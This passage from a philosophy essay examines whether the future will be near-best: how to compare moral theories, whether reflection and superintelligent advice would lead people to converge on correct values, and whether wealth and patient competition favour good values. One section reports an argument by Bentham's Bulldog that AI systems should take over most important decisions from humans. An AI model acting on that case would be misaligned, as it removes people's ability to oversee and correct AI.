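A historical example shows what is wrong with the equal-gap method. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, which raised estimates of the resources humanity might one day affect by a factor of more than a billion. On a theory without limits, the best feasible future became better by the same factor. If that future was still assigned a value of 1, the value of saving a particular life fell to less than a billionth of what it had been. A person averaging her theories in this way would have had to give almost no weight to the unlimited theory in ordinary choices, merely because astronomers had discovered that the universe was larger.

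One alternative is to compare the theories in pairs. The theory without limits and the theory that limits only goodness treat suffering in the same way, so a natural assumption is that the worst future is equally bad on both. The table gives that future a value of −1 on the unlimited theory and −10,000 on the other, so every number in the "No limits" row has to be multiplied by 10,000. The two theories that limit goodness give good futures the same values and need no adjustment. On this common scale, the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unlimited theory and 1 on each of the others, while Common-sense utopia is worth 1, 0.8 and 0.8. The average value of Common-sense utopia relative to the best future is then about 0.00026, down from 0.533, even though the credence in each theory is unchanged.

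The choice of method can also reverse a decision. Forethought compares a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia take the best and worst values in the table, the equal-gap method gives the cautious option about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. Pairwise comparison gives them about 167 and 1,667, making the ambitious option ten times better. Variance normalisation, which equalises how widely value varies across outcomes on each theory, makes them nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

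Moorhouse and MacAskill favour the pairwise and variance methods over equal gaps. Under both methods, the difference in value between extinction and the best future is larger on theories that put no ceiling on value, so the average across theories is fussy even for someone with considerable credence in easygoing views. They also report a contrary argument that, behind a veil of ignorance about what the universe is like, a supporter of an unlimited theory would give up most of her influence in our world to have the most influence in worlds with far more potential value.

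*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the methods that favour high stakes also have a problem. Suppose that theories share a common unit, such as the badness of stubbing a toe. A theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones will then outweigh a likelier theory on which they are ten times better. But a theory on which they are a hundred thousand times better will outweigh the first theory in turn, unless it is at least a hundred times less credible, and it is hard to see what would justify such a sharp drop in credibility. The same reasoning applies to a factor of ten billion, and the expected value of the best future is soon no longer finite. A pessimist who reaches a low estimate by letting the highest-stakes theories dominate has to explain why this process should stop before then.

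## Judging whether reflection would lead people to correct values

If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, a civilisation is unlikely to reach one unless people aim at it. Cosmic optimists expect people to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill assess this expectation under good conditions, with no early lock-in or similar obstacle.

### The three parts of full convergence

Full convergence means that most people with power come to share a moral view, that the view is correct, and that it moves them to act. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

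People might all agree on a mistaken view and devote whole galaxies to it. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned and undated early draft, describes one way this could happen, in which many different civilisations end up with values that help them gain economic power or a large population but have little to do with what is good. People might also all know what is good but not act on it, just as some people today believe they should give more to charity and don't. Or a few thousand people might hold the correct view and act on it while billions of others do neither.

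Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 70% chance that most people will come to agree, a 70% chance that they are right if they agree, and a 70% chance that they act on the view if it is right. The chance of full convergence, which requires all three, is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. To be more confident, the optimist needs a reason to expect the three to occur together. For instance, if people tended to believe moral truths because they were true, this would lead them both to agree and to be right.

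People must also want to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice works to relieve poverty and believes that nothing she could do would be better. If she would continue even after learning that something else was better, she wants a particular thing that she happens to think is good. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de re*. If she would switch, she wants whatever is good, which they call wanting it *de dicto*. MacAskill compares two customers who ask to speak to the manager. One asks because the manager is a friend. The other has a complaint and wants to speak to whoever is in charge, so she has a reason to find out who that is. Similarly, someone who wants the good *de dicto* has a reason to investigate ethics and to change course if the answer is unexpected.

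Caring about goodness as such has a poor reputation in academic philosophy. Critics think it is a kind of fetish, and that a good person cares instead about friends, strangers and justice. MacAskill acknowledges the criticism but thinks a near-best future may depend on some people having this motive, because hitting a narrow target without aiming at it would be a coincidence.

Even full convergence on the correct values would not guarantee a good future. Competition might set civilisation on a course that almost nobody wants. People might also share the right values but hold false beliefs about the facts, if false beliefs spread more easily than true ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that some ideas might be so contagious that anyone who considers them would probably adopt them and then be less likely to change their mind again.

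### Present moral agreement

Optimists can point out that people with very different worldviews already agree on a lot. They want health, wealth and freedom for themselves and others, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. If better information resolved all such disagreements, people might have nearly the same values.

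But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people ultimately value. A civilisation that could design minds, for example, would have reason to create very different futures depending on which theory of wellbeing it accepted.

The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, compares moral systems to the train lines around San Francisco. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but then they split, with the Red Line going to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. In his analogy, moral systems likewise agree in ordinary life but diverge widely outside it.

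Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also cite the countries that abolished slavery under British pressure, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Such agreement is weak evidence about what those people would have concluded on their own.

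Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that humanity has done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In their simplest model, everyone's moral view starts at the same point on a plane and then takes random steps, independently of the others. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so people who have reflected a hundred times as long are on average ten times as far apart. This distance is also √2 times the expected distance of each view from the starting point. Technology could lengthen the steps, since people may be able to alter their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different personalities.

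The model builds in the pessimist's conclusion, because nothing in it draws the walkers towards any particular place. If a correct view pulled them even weakly, the distances between them would stop growing once the pull balanced the random steps. With or without the pull, walkers who have just started will be close together. So present agreement is poor evidence for optimism, and the random walk is not evidence against it.

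The optimist also needs more than broad agreement. Suppose two people with different moral views each rank the improvements they would make to the world. Both lists start with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and a great many of the later entries may match too. Eventually the lists differ, and a civilisation may then have to choose a path that leads to a near-best future on one view and rules one out on the other.

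### Past moral progress

Over the past few centuries, prevailing views about slavery, civil rights, democracy, women and sex have improved, at least according to most people now. The World Values Survey, which Forethought cites, finds that as societies industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work, their values become more secular and less traditional, and emphasise self-expression more and survival less. Most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If greater wisdom and education caused these changes, more of both should bring further progress.

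The historical trend in values is hard to judge because the people judging it are products of it. To illustrate this, MacAskill borrows an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Friends stand at different points along a beach at sunset, and each sees the sun's reflection as a line across the water pointing straight at them. Each may feel lucky to be standing in the right place. Similarly, people with modern values will naturally find that history has been heading towards their values.

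The trend has other possible explanations. If China had had the industrial revolution, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. Liberal values may have spread because they help industrial economies grow, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that none of these causes would keep improving people's values if machines made human labour economically worthless.

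The modern trend took place in a closely connected world, so it is hard to know how much of it to count as evidence that reflection leads people to particular moral conclusions. The evidence would be much better if societies without contact had reached the same conclusions because similar causes were at work in each. *Should we expect moral convergence?* distinguishes such shared causes from the influence of one society on another.

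Values may not be converging. MacAskill cites a 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that the values of Western countries and the rest of the world had grown further apart over about 40 years. Acceptance of things like divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, but stayed level or declined in Africa and Asia. MacAskill had not checked the study closely, and the result depends on which values one measures.

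Whether there has been overall progress also depends on the moral view used to judge it. A total utilitarian may regard the shift to small families as an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have over a billion people, most of whom would enjoy life in a rich democracy. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

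The most serious problem with extending the trend may be that many past victories depended on the victims, who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. People who will never exist can't complain that nobody created them. Digital minds might be able to complain, but their designers could make them enjoy servitude, even if the servitude is bad. An optimist can answer that progress doesn't always require the victims to speak, since humans campaign on behalf of animals. But those campaigns have so far coincided with a vast expansion of the practice they oppose.

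### Better reasoning and better advice

Perhaps moral disagreement persists because ethics is too hard for human brains. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that our most celebrated philosophers are "like dogs walking on their hind legs", barely able to do philosophy at all. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might do it properly. It could correct people's factual errors and point out mistakes in their reasoning that they would recognise at once. Each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept most of this, and think AI will very likely come to reason about ethics better than any human can.

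Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will ask for this kind of help, because people today don't generally behave as if they were deeply ignorant about ethics and eager to learn. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook to help them put it into practice, and seldom hire someone to tell them that their values are wrong. An environmentalist or a religious believer with a superintelligent adviser might likewise tell it to take their basic commitments as given. Others would just want advice on getting more of what they already like.

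People who did ask what they would value after reflection might reject the answer. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after many years of earnest reflection you would no longer see any reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. An adviser could try to explain the reasoning, but an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may not persuade you in an afternoon. Forethought compares the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

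An optimist may think this underestimates good teachers, since people already trust physicists about conclusions they could never have reached themselves. But trusting a physicist rarely requires people to give up what they care about most, and they are much less willing to defer to experts on ethics.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, agrees that people would probably disbelieve or ignore unwelcome moral advice, and concludes that AI systems should make most of the important decisions themselves. The systems would have to be well tested, care about finding moral truths, and be willing to change their values in response to arguments. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that if there are moral truths, such systems would probably find them and produce an optimal world. If there are none, the systems would work out a compromise between the views that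 people would reach on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that this compromise would have less than 10% of the value of the optimal world, and that continued human control would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, or under 1% of the optimum.

This proposal still faces the problem of motivation, because people who won't take moral advice from an AI would have to agree to let it rule. Bentham's Bulldog suggests they might agree gradually, as digital minds gain political rights and come to outnumber humans, or through a bargain in which each side consents because it expects the AI to confirm its views. The bargain could work even if most sides were wrong, but someone would first have to build AI systems that pursue the good, whatever it turns out to be.

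Optimists also expect rising wealth and the success of patient savers to favour good values, but neither would tell people which values are good.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realism seems to favour the optimist, because if there are moral truths, everyone could discover them through reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that full convergence is more likely if realism is true. But a moral truth that doesn't depend on what people want may also be very far from what they want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the correct view would strike most people as strange, even alien. People would then be less likely to do what is right, even though they would be more likely to agree about what that is.

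How much learning the moral truth would change what people do depends on the connection between moral belief and motivation. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without becoming any less inclined to steal. If they are right, a whole civilisation could learn the moral truth and carry on as before. *Should we expect moral convergence?* includes an argument that an externalist should not expect moral convergence, because nothing on this view draws people towards the truth. This doesn't follow, because externalism allows people to lack any desire to do what is right but doesn't say that they will. If most people happen to want the good, whatever it turns out to be, learning what it is would be enough to motivate them to pursue it.

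Internalists think that believing something to be wrong necessarily makes a person somewhat averse to it. If they are right, people with accurate moral beliefs would be motivated to act on them, but people might therefore prefer not to find out what is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this may be why many of us dislike lectures about our duty to give to charity.

An individual can probably stay deliberately ignorant more easily than a civilisation can. To avoid a truth, a person has to suspect what accepting it would require of them and keep away from everyone who already believes it. That would be difficult in a society where AI advisers could explain that truth to anyone who asked. If internalism is true and the arguments are clear, the optimist's position is fairly strong unless somebody controls what people can learn.

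Another worry is that the arguments might not be clear to creatures like us. The draft notes that primates, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers, happened to develop higher intelligence on Earth, and that this ancestry will strongly influence what humans end up wanting. It would be remarkable luck if primates had started close enough to the truth to find it when the others would not. The draft replies that luck may be unnecessary if the truth attracts rational minds as strongly as it does in mathematics, where a clever lobster would presumably reach the same arithmetic as a human.

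People might be drawn to correct values because good experiences reveal their own value. On this view, goodness is a property of some conscious experiences, and having such an experience makes a person likely to believe that it is good. People who tried a wide range of experiences and wanted to do right would then come to agree about what to create more of. *Should we expect moral convergence?* favours a view like this but adds that it is almost certainly mistaken. Forethought notes that if the view were true, even selfish people might be drawn towards the best experiences, because they would want those experiences for themselves.

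People would still have to find the best experiences. If some unusual state of matter supported experiences a hundred times better than any others, a civilisation that never tried it would miss 99% of the value available. Humans may also be unable to have the best experiences without becoming a different kind of being, just as a bat can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Someone who wanted only her own happiness would have no reason to create such experiences for others. The view explains at most how a person learns that an experience is good, not whether she will spend a galaxy's resources on giving it to strangers.

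### If there are no moral truths

If anti-realism is true and what is right depends on what people want, nobody needs to discover something alien and then find the will to act on it. The difficulty is instead that different people want different things. On the simplest version, subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Future society would then have correct values only if it came to share your present preferences, and it can't share everyone's present preferences.

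More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what you would prefer after some ideal process of reflection. Full convergence would then require everyone's process to lead to nearly the same preferences. In *The Moral Problem*, as quoted in *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Michael Smith writes that claims about what we have reason to do can be true only if fully rational creatures would converge in their desires, and that we can have "some confidence" that they would. David Sobel, in *From Valuing to Value*, thinks convergence unlikely but still ties value to idealised preferences. David Lewis leaves open whether people would converge.

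Smith and Sobel also differ about what a failure to converge would mean. If Smith is right that these truths require convergence, there would be none without it. On Sobel's view, there would still be facts about what is valuable for each person, but they would differ from person to person. A failure to converge would therefore be a bigger problem for an optimist of Smith's type. Smith's claim is also bolder than it may sound, because it concerns all fully rational creatures, not just humans.

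Moorhouse and MacAskill agree with those who expect people to diverge. They imagine two people who have become classical utilitarians, which is far more agreement than most people will reach. The two still have to agree on what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. Derek Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If so, "pleasure" doesn't refer to a single thing that both utilitarians could maximise.

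A possible answer is that people are attracted to some of their mental states and repelled by others, which gives everyone the same target. MacAskill finds this interesting but insufficient. Many people value hard exercise, sad films and leaving their comfort zone, and addicts can strongly crave experiences they don't value at all.

The process of reflection leaves just as much open. People have to decide how far to resolve conflicts among their preferences, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, which arguments should persuade them, and how much they are willing to change. Someone who rejects objective moral truths because they seem mysterious has little reason to think there are objectively correct ways to make these choices, since an objective standard of reflection is mysterious in much the same way.

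Some theories make convergence much easier. One holds, roughly, that morality is the set of practices that people settle on for reasons other than chance. The draft's objection is that this gives strange results when we can influence what people will settle on. If doing A would lead everyone to approve of A, and doing B would lead everyone to approve of B, then whichever we did would turn out to have been right.

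### Whether human values would agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a well-known version of idealised preference for humanity as a whole. He proposed that a powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree, so the proposal is most attractive if they agree about a great deal.

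Carlsmith argues that this hope conflicts with Yudkowsky's reasons for fearing AI. Yudkowsky thinks that human value is fragile, so that a future lacking one important ingredient may be worth almost nothing. One of his examples is a future without boredom, in which beings repeat a single perfect experience forever. He also thinks that reality corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects mistaken goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, adds that the first AI minds will be messy combinations of improvised parts, and that their eventual goals will depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts.

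Carlsmith asks which part of this does not apply to people. Human minds are tangled too, and people sort out their conflicts in different ways. Some of his friends would happily accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of simulated bliss, outcomes that Yudkowsky regards as the loss of nearly everything. Two utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each might then see little value in a universe full of the other's. Carlsmith calls the claim that humans would reliably converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks that very many humans, given control of the future, would do far better than an arbitrary AI, and he does not conclude that people's values are as foreign to one another as such an AI's would be.

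Someone who expects people to agree after reflection can answer that many of the most visible conflicts depend on factual mistakes. A Catholic and an atheist want very different worlds, but one of them is wrong about whether God exists, and reflection might settle the question. Many other differences are matters of taste, and in a universe with ample resources each person can live as they like. The defender of this view may also expect people who have reflected to care a great deal about others getting what they want.

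MacAskill has heard this last reply from several commenters and doubts it. After enough reflection, both you and the people you now resemble may have changed beyond recognition. He says that expecting to still agree may be like a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

His comparison is a good answer to someone who expects to stay similar to others. It is less effective against someone who expects to want other people's wishes fulfilled even if she finds them strange. She can be optimistic without expecting convergence, because many different futures would satisfy her as long as their inhabitants got what they wanted. She would lose this reason for optimism if her concern for others' wishes turned out to be a minor part of what she wanted on reflection.

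### The immortal dictator

An immortal world dictator is a useful test of what an optimist believes. He faces no competition from other societies, so the outcome depends on his values and on what he learns. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that the resulting world could apparently be anything from the worst possible, if that was what he wanted, to the best.

A bold optimist, who thinks that almost every surviving civilisation ends up near the best future, has to include one ruled by a dictator. The dictator might not care about the moral truth, or might deliberately avoid learning it. The optimist therefore has to assume that the truth is nearly impossible not to learn and that anyone who believes it will be motivated by it. These are strong assumptions, because a dictator can silence anyone who tries to explain ethics to him.

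An optimist may believe that any starting point above some threshold of decency leads to a near-best future. This optimist can accept that cruel dictators fall below this threshold, so the relevant case is a ruler who is fairly decent and somewhat selfish, with ordinary moral opinions. If the optimist is right, it should make almost no difference which decent person rules. Anyone who would care very much whether a kind Buddhist or a kind libertarian ruled forever therefore has some doubt about the threshold.

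The more modest optimist expects convergence only among humans and only under good conditions. Whether this optimist should accept a randomly chosen dictator depends on how people are supposed to converge. If each would reach the truth by reflecting alone, then most people would also reach it as dictators, and a ruler chosen at random would probably do well. But if people correct their errors mainly by arguing with others who are free to disagree, dictatorship removes the process that convergence depends on. Such an optimist can consistently reject the dictator, but has to add the substantial condition that open debate survives.

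MacAskill reports in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that even some anti-realists think a world under one ruler could well end up near-best. To think this, an anti-realist has to believe that the ruler would come to want nearly what she herself would want on reflection, or that the ruler would let people live as they chose and that this is most of what she cares about.

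### Three scenarios for convergence

Forethought distinguishes three possibilities, each of which assumes good conditions:

- No convergence: beings who start with different preferences almost never come to share correct values and act on them.
- Human-only convergence: humans generally do so with one another, but aliens and AI systems generally don't join them.
- Broad convergence: a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems all do so.

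Moorhouse and MacAskill think human-only convergence, the middle position, is the least likely of the three, because they consider shared human preferences too imprecise. Evolution gave people broadly similar feelings about food, pain, children and company, but not about which of countless possible digital experiences is best, since their ancestors never had to choose. Forethought compares expecting shared preferences to settle this to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Experiences that reveal their own value could make people's values converge, but would probably do the same for other minds.

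Human-only convergence, the middle position, is also somewhat suspicious. It requires reflection to overcome the differences among humans but not the larger differences between humans and aliens. That is possible, but it needs an explanation, whereas the other two scenarios apply the same rule to every kind of mind.

A defender of the middle position can reply that good experiences may reveal their value, but only to beings who can have them. Humans have similar nervous systems, so one person can usually confirm what another discovers about joy or beauty. An AI that had no experiences, or very different ones, would lack this evidence. Humans would then converge because of something real, but many other minds would not reach the same values. This possibility is a serious gap in the argument against the middle position, although the reply is weaker if no human could have the best experiences.

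The defender can also question whether small differences between people matter as much as the argument requires. If two people reason in similar ways from similar starting points, they will end up close together unless reflection magnifies their differences. The needle-in-a-haystack comparison depends on reflection doing this, or on nothing guiding the choice. Nobody has observed human reflection continuing for long enough to know whether it magnifies differences. If the range of near-best futures is wider than Moorhouse and MacAskill think, rough agreement among humans may be enough.

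How much anyone can accomplish depends on which scenario is true. If there is no convergence, gaining as much power as possible may seem like the only way to get a good future. Forethought gives an example in which you hold a billionth of all power and the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all of it. If you spent your life multiplying your power a hundredfold, that fraction would rise to a millionth.

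Now suppose there is broad convergence, with an 80% chance of Surviving and a Flourishing of 10%. Raising the chance of Surviving by one part in 100,000 adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or a millionth of the best feasible future. This is about what a lifetime of seeking power achieved in the other case. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devoted a lifetime to the problem could do better than this, so they act mostly on the assumption that broad convergence is true.

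The comparison treats a millionth of the value in one scenario as equal to a millionth in the other. An anti-realist might object that the two share no common scale. MacAskill believes that, if anything, broad convergence deserves extra weight. He thinks that, on reflection, he would be much more likely to care about what happens on a cosmic scale if broad convergence were true, and that his considered preferences would probably be closer to common sense if it were not. He calls this second reason for focusing on broad convergence much more debatable. Someone who would care just as much about the far future without convergence has no reason to accept it.

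## Judging whether wealth and competition favour good values

Most of civilisation's resources could go towards good ends even if most people never reach correct moral views through reflection. People who become extremely rich may run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on others. And if people who care about the distant future save more than everyone else, they may eventually own most of the wealth.

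### What people do with great wealth

Forethought expects that once AI has automated the economy, the people who make society's decisions will be millions or even billions of times richer than they are today. Most people have both selfish and moral desires, and the selfish ones are usually satisfied sooner. A second home adds less to someone's life than the first did, but saving a second child does as much good as saving the first.

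MacAskill represents this with a utility function, a formula for how well a person's spending satisfies her wants:

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

Here x is what she spends on herself, y is what she spends on moral ends, and f rises ever more slowly. If f(x) = 100,000 × ln(x), with spending in dollars a year, one more dollar spent on herself adds 100,000/x, and one more dollar spent on moral ends always adds 1. So she spends her first $100,000 each year on herself and every further dollar on moral ends.

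| Yearly income | Spent on herself | Share spent on moral ends |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $1 million | $100,000 | 90% |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | 99.99% |

If she cared less about morality, she would still start giving, but at a higher income. If each dollar spent on moral goals added 0.01 to her utility instead of 1, she would keep the first $10 million, but with an income of $1 billion she would still give away 99% of it.

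This result depends on the value of extra spending falling more slowly for moral wants than for selfish ones. Suppose we replace y with a function g(y) that also flattens, so that U = 94 ln(x) + 6 ln(y). She then gives away 6% of her income whether she earns $50,000 or $50 billion. Someone who gives to feel that she has done her share might behave this way.

Some selfish wants may also never be satisfied. Forethought points out that a person can coherently want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. She might collect galaxies, or build more and more shrines to herself. Other wants are positional, meaning they depend on having more than someone else. If two rivals each want more galaxy-sized art installations than the other, no number will satisfy them both.

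Suppose the woman in the example also wants copies of herself, and each dollar spent on them adds 1.01. She now spends about $99,000 a year on ordinary comforts and everything else on copies. She spends nothing on moral ends at any income, although she wants them almost as much as copies. Real people don't divide their money this strictly, but the example shows that great wealth favours whichever wants are slowest to be satisfied, and those may be selfish.

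Even moral wants that never fill up may be mistaken, and the formula would still count spending on them as part of y.

Today's billionaires provide some evidence about what very rich people do with their money. Together they own about $16 trillion, which would return $800 billion a year if it earned 5% after inflation. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return. More generally, the rich don't seem to give a noticeably larger share of their money than others do, and within rich countries they may give a smaller share.

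These figures count against the simplest version of the argument. Someone with $1 billion and a 5% return has $50 million a year, and in the first example she would give away 99.8% of it. To give only 6%, she would have to find $47 million worth of things each year that she would rather buy for herself.

But the evidence is weak. The $50 billion is a rough estimate. MacAskill started from a figure of $190 billion for giving in 2022 by everyone worth more than $30 million, and assumed that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, gave about a quarter of it. The 5% return is also an assumption. Billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so their giving may be 20–50% of what they spend, and some of what they reinvest may go to charity later. Nobody alive today is as rich as the people the argument is about. Forethought concludes that a larger share of resources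 will probably go to altruistic ends in future, but doesn't think the argument shows that most will.

The surplus might not last. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing. Population growth could then push it back down to subsistence, leaving people little to spend on moral ends. Assadi adds that how quickly selfish wants are satisfied depends on human psychology, which may change.

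### Whether patience wins

Many people expect long competition to reward ruthlessness and selfishness. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that it rewards patience, and that patient people are mostly altruistic. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, restates his argument as three premises and disputes all of them:

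1. The people who care most about the long-run future will have disproportionate influence over it.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's, as judged by Christiano's own values.
3. If both of these are true, the future will be good.

Christiano supports the first premise by arguing that natural selection does not favour selfish goals as such, because people have the same reasons to survive and expand whatever they ultimately want from the future. Suppose you want to fill the universe with copies of yourself and I want to fill it with happy people. If I began by making people happy, you would take all the territory, so I will gather resources and defend myself just as you do, and make people happy later.

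Christiano thinks selection does favour caring about later times, a tendency he calls "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future". Patient investors save more and end up richer. Some people may have more children because they want to influence the future, and those who care about politics a century from now will work on that instead of this year's victories. Suppose that patient people own 1% of all wealth and that their wealth grows by 5% a year, while everyone else's grows by 3%. After 100 years patient people own only about 6%, but after 500 years they own more than 99%.

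History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so they had to evolve direct urges to eat, compete and reproduce. Parents also can't reliably pass on their values. Organisations have a similar problem. As a foundation grows, it has to hire new staff, and its values gradually drift back towards those of the population they come from. Machine intelligences might have neither limitation, because their makers could choose their goals directly and copy them exactly.

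In the comments on Christiano's post, one reader objected that minds able to keep their values fixed might be too inefficient to survive against rivals built differently. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory first. He thought people would probably manage the transition to such machines well, but put the probability below 90%.

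An irreversible victory is a serious exception. Forethought notes that patient savers won't have had time to get rich if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last. In the example above, they still owned only about 6% after a century.

Crawford has a different objection to the first premise. Thoughtful people who care about the long run may hesitate to do anything drastic, because they know that much is at stake, find the results hard to predict, and are unsure of their own values. Meanwhile, people who don't care about the distant future can still change it. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have long-term effects whether or not Trump was thinking about them. This is a good reason to doubt that patient people will control the next few decades, but a weaker reason to doubt Christiano's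 claim about the next thousand years, unless someone's short-sighted choices turn out to be permanent.

#### Patient people with bad values

The second premise is about what patient people want. Christiano notes that people tend to give more socially admirable answers when they think about the distant future, and that most would rather act on considered values than lock in hasty ones. Even those who favour their own nation or family seldom want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. He also argues that wanting one group to flourish is not so different from wanting people in general to flourish, if what distinguishes the group is morally unimportant. He admits his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

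But patient people can have very different goals. Someone might care about her own pleasure in a million years as much as her pleasure today, or work for centuries towards a terrible ideology. It might even be right to discount the future, as Forethought says, in which case selection for patience would favour a mistake.

Crawford studies the problem of patient fanatics with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population. If xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate, then:

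dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A group's share of the population grows when it spreads faster than average. Suppose that people with roughly Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while everyone else is short-sighted and spreads at a rate of 1. They reach about 10% after five steps and 60% after ten, and eventually approach 100%. With a smaller advantage, growth takes longer. At a rate of 1.1, they need about 17 steps to reach 5%, not the 7 that Crawford gives.

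If we add one group of fanatics that starts at 0.2% of the population and spreads at a rate of 1.8, the altruists grow to just over 20% after about eight steps. By then the fanatics are about half the population, the average rate has reached 1.5, and the altruists shrink from that point on.

All the rates are invented, and Crawford agrees that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. In another of his examples, the altruists start at 5% and always spread at 1.5. The remaining 95% belong to ten fanatical groups, which take turns spreading at 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, so the altruists eventually outnumber them.

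Crawford mentions Nazism and Maoism among the ideologies that spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval. Nazism lost power after twelve years, which fits the example with ten groups better than the one with a single group that keeps winning. So history may support Christiano's view of the very long run. But a fanatical group that succeeds for only a decade could still prevail if it makes its rule permanent in that time.

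The influence of a set of values also depends on more than how many people hold it. People who reason well and cooperate may achieve more than their numbers suggest, but fanatics may be readier to seize power and silence critics. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to these outcomes.

He challenges the third premise by arguing that good people with complete control could still fail. They might build AI systems that don't share their goals, or succeed and later find they had chosen the wrong goals. An optimist can accept this as a real risk, since Christiano was arguing only about what is likely.

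More importantly for cosmic optimism, Christiano's argument doesn't support the claim that the future will be near-best, even if all three of its premises are true. By his own estimate, a mixture of humanity's long-term values, with successful bargaining, would be worse than his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". Even if his own values would lead to a near-best future, a factor of 10 would make the mixture worth about 0.1, the top of MacAskill's range for Flourishing. The argument is still hopeful compared with the view that selfishness will win.

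### Whether competition wears values away

Christiano assumes that patient people can compete as hard as their rivals and still keep their values. The opposite worry is that competition will eliminate whatever is valuable but not useful.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, thinks technology will loosen the constraints that made many human traits useful. People who gave up those traits could then outcompete people who kept them, even if almost everyone thought the traits worth keeping. Sotala illustrates this with Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that evolved in a test tube containing everything it needed to copy itself. Strands that had lost unnecessary parts copied faster and outcompeted the original.

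Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He argues that this has happened before, with the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and nearly everyone became a farmer, though humanity never decided to farm.

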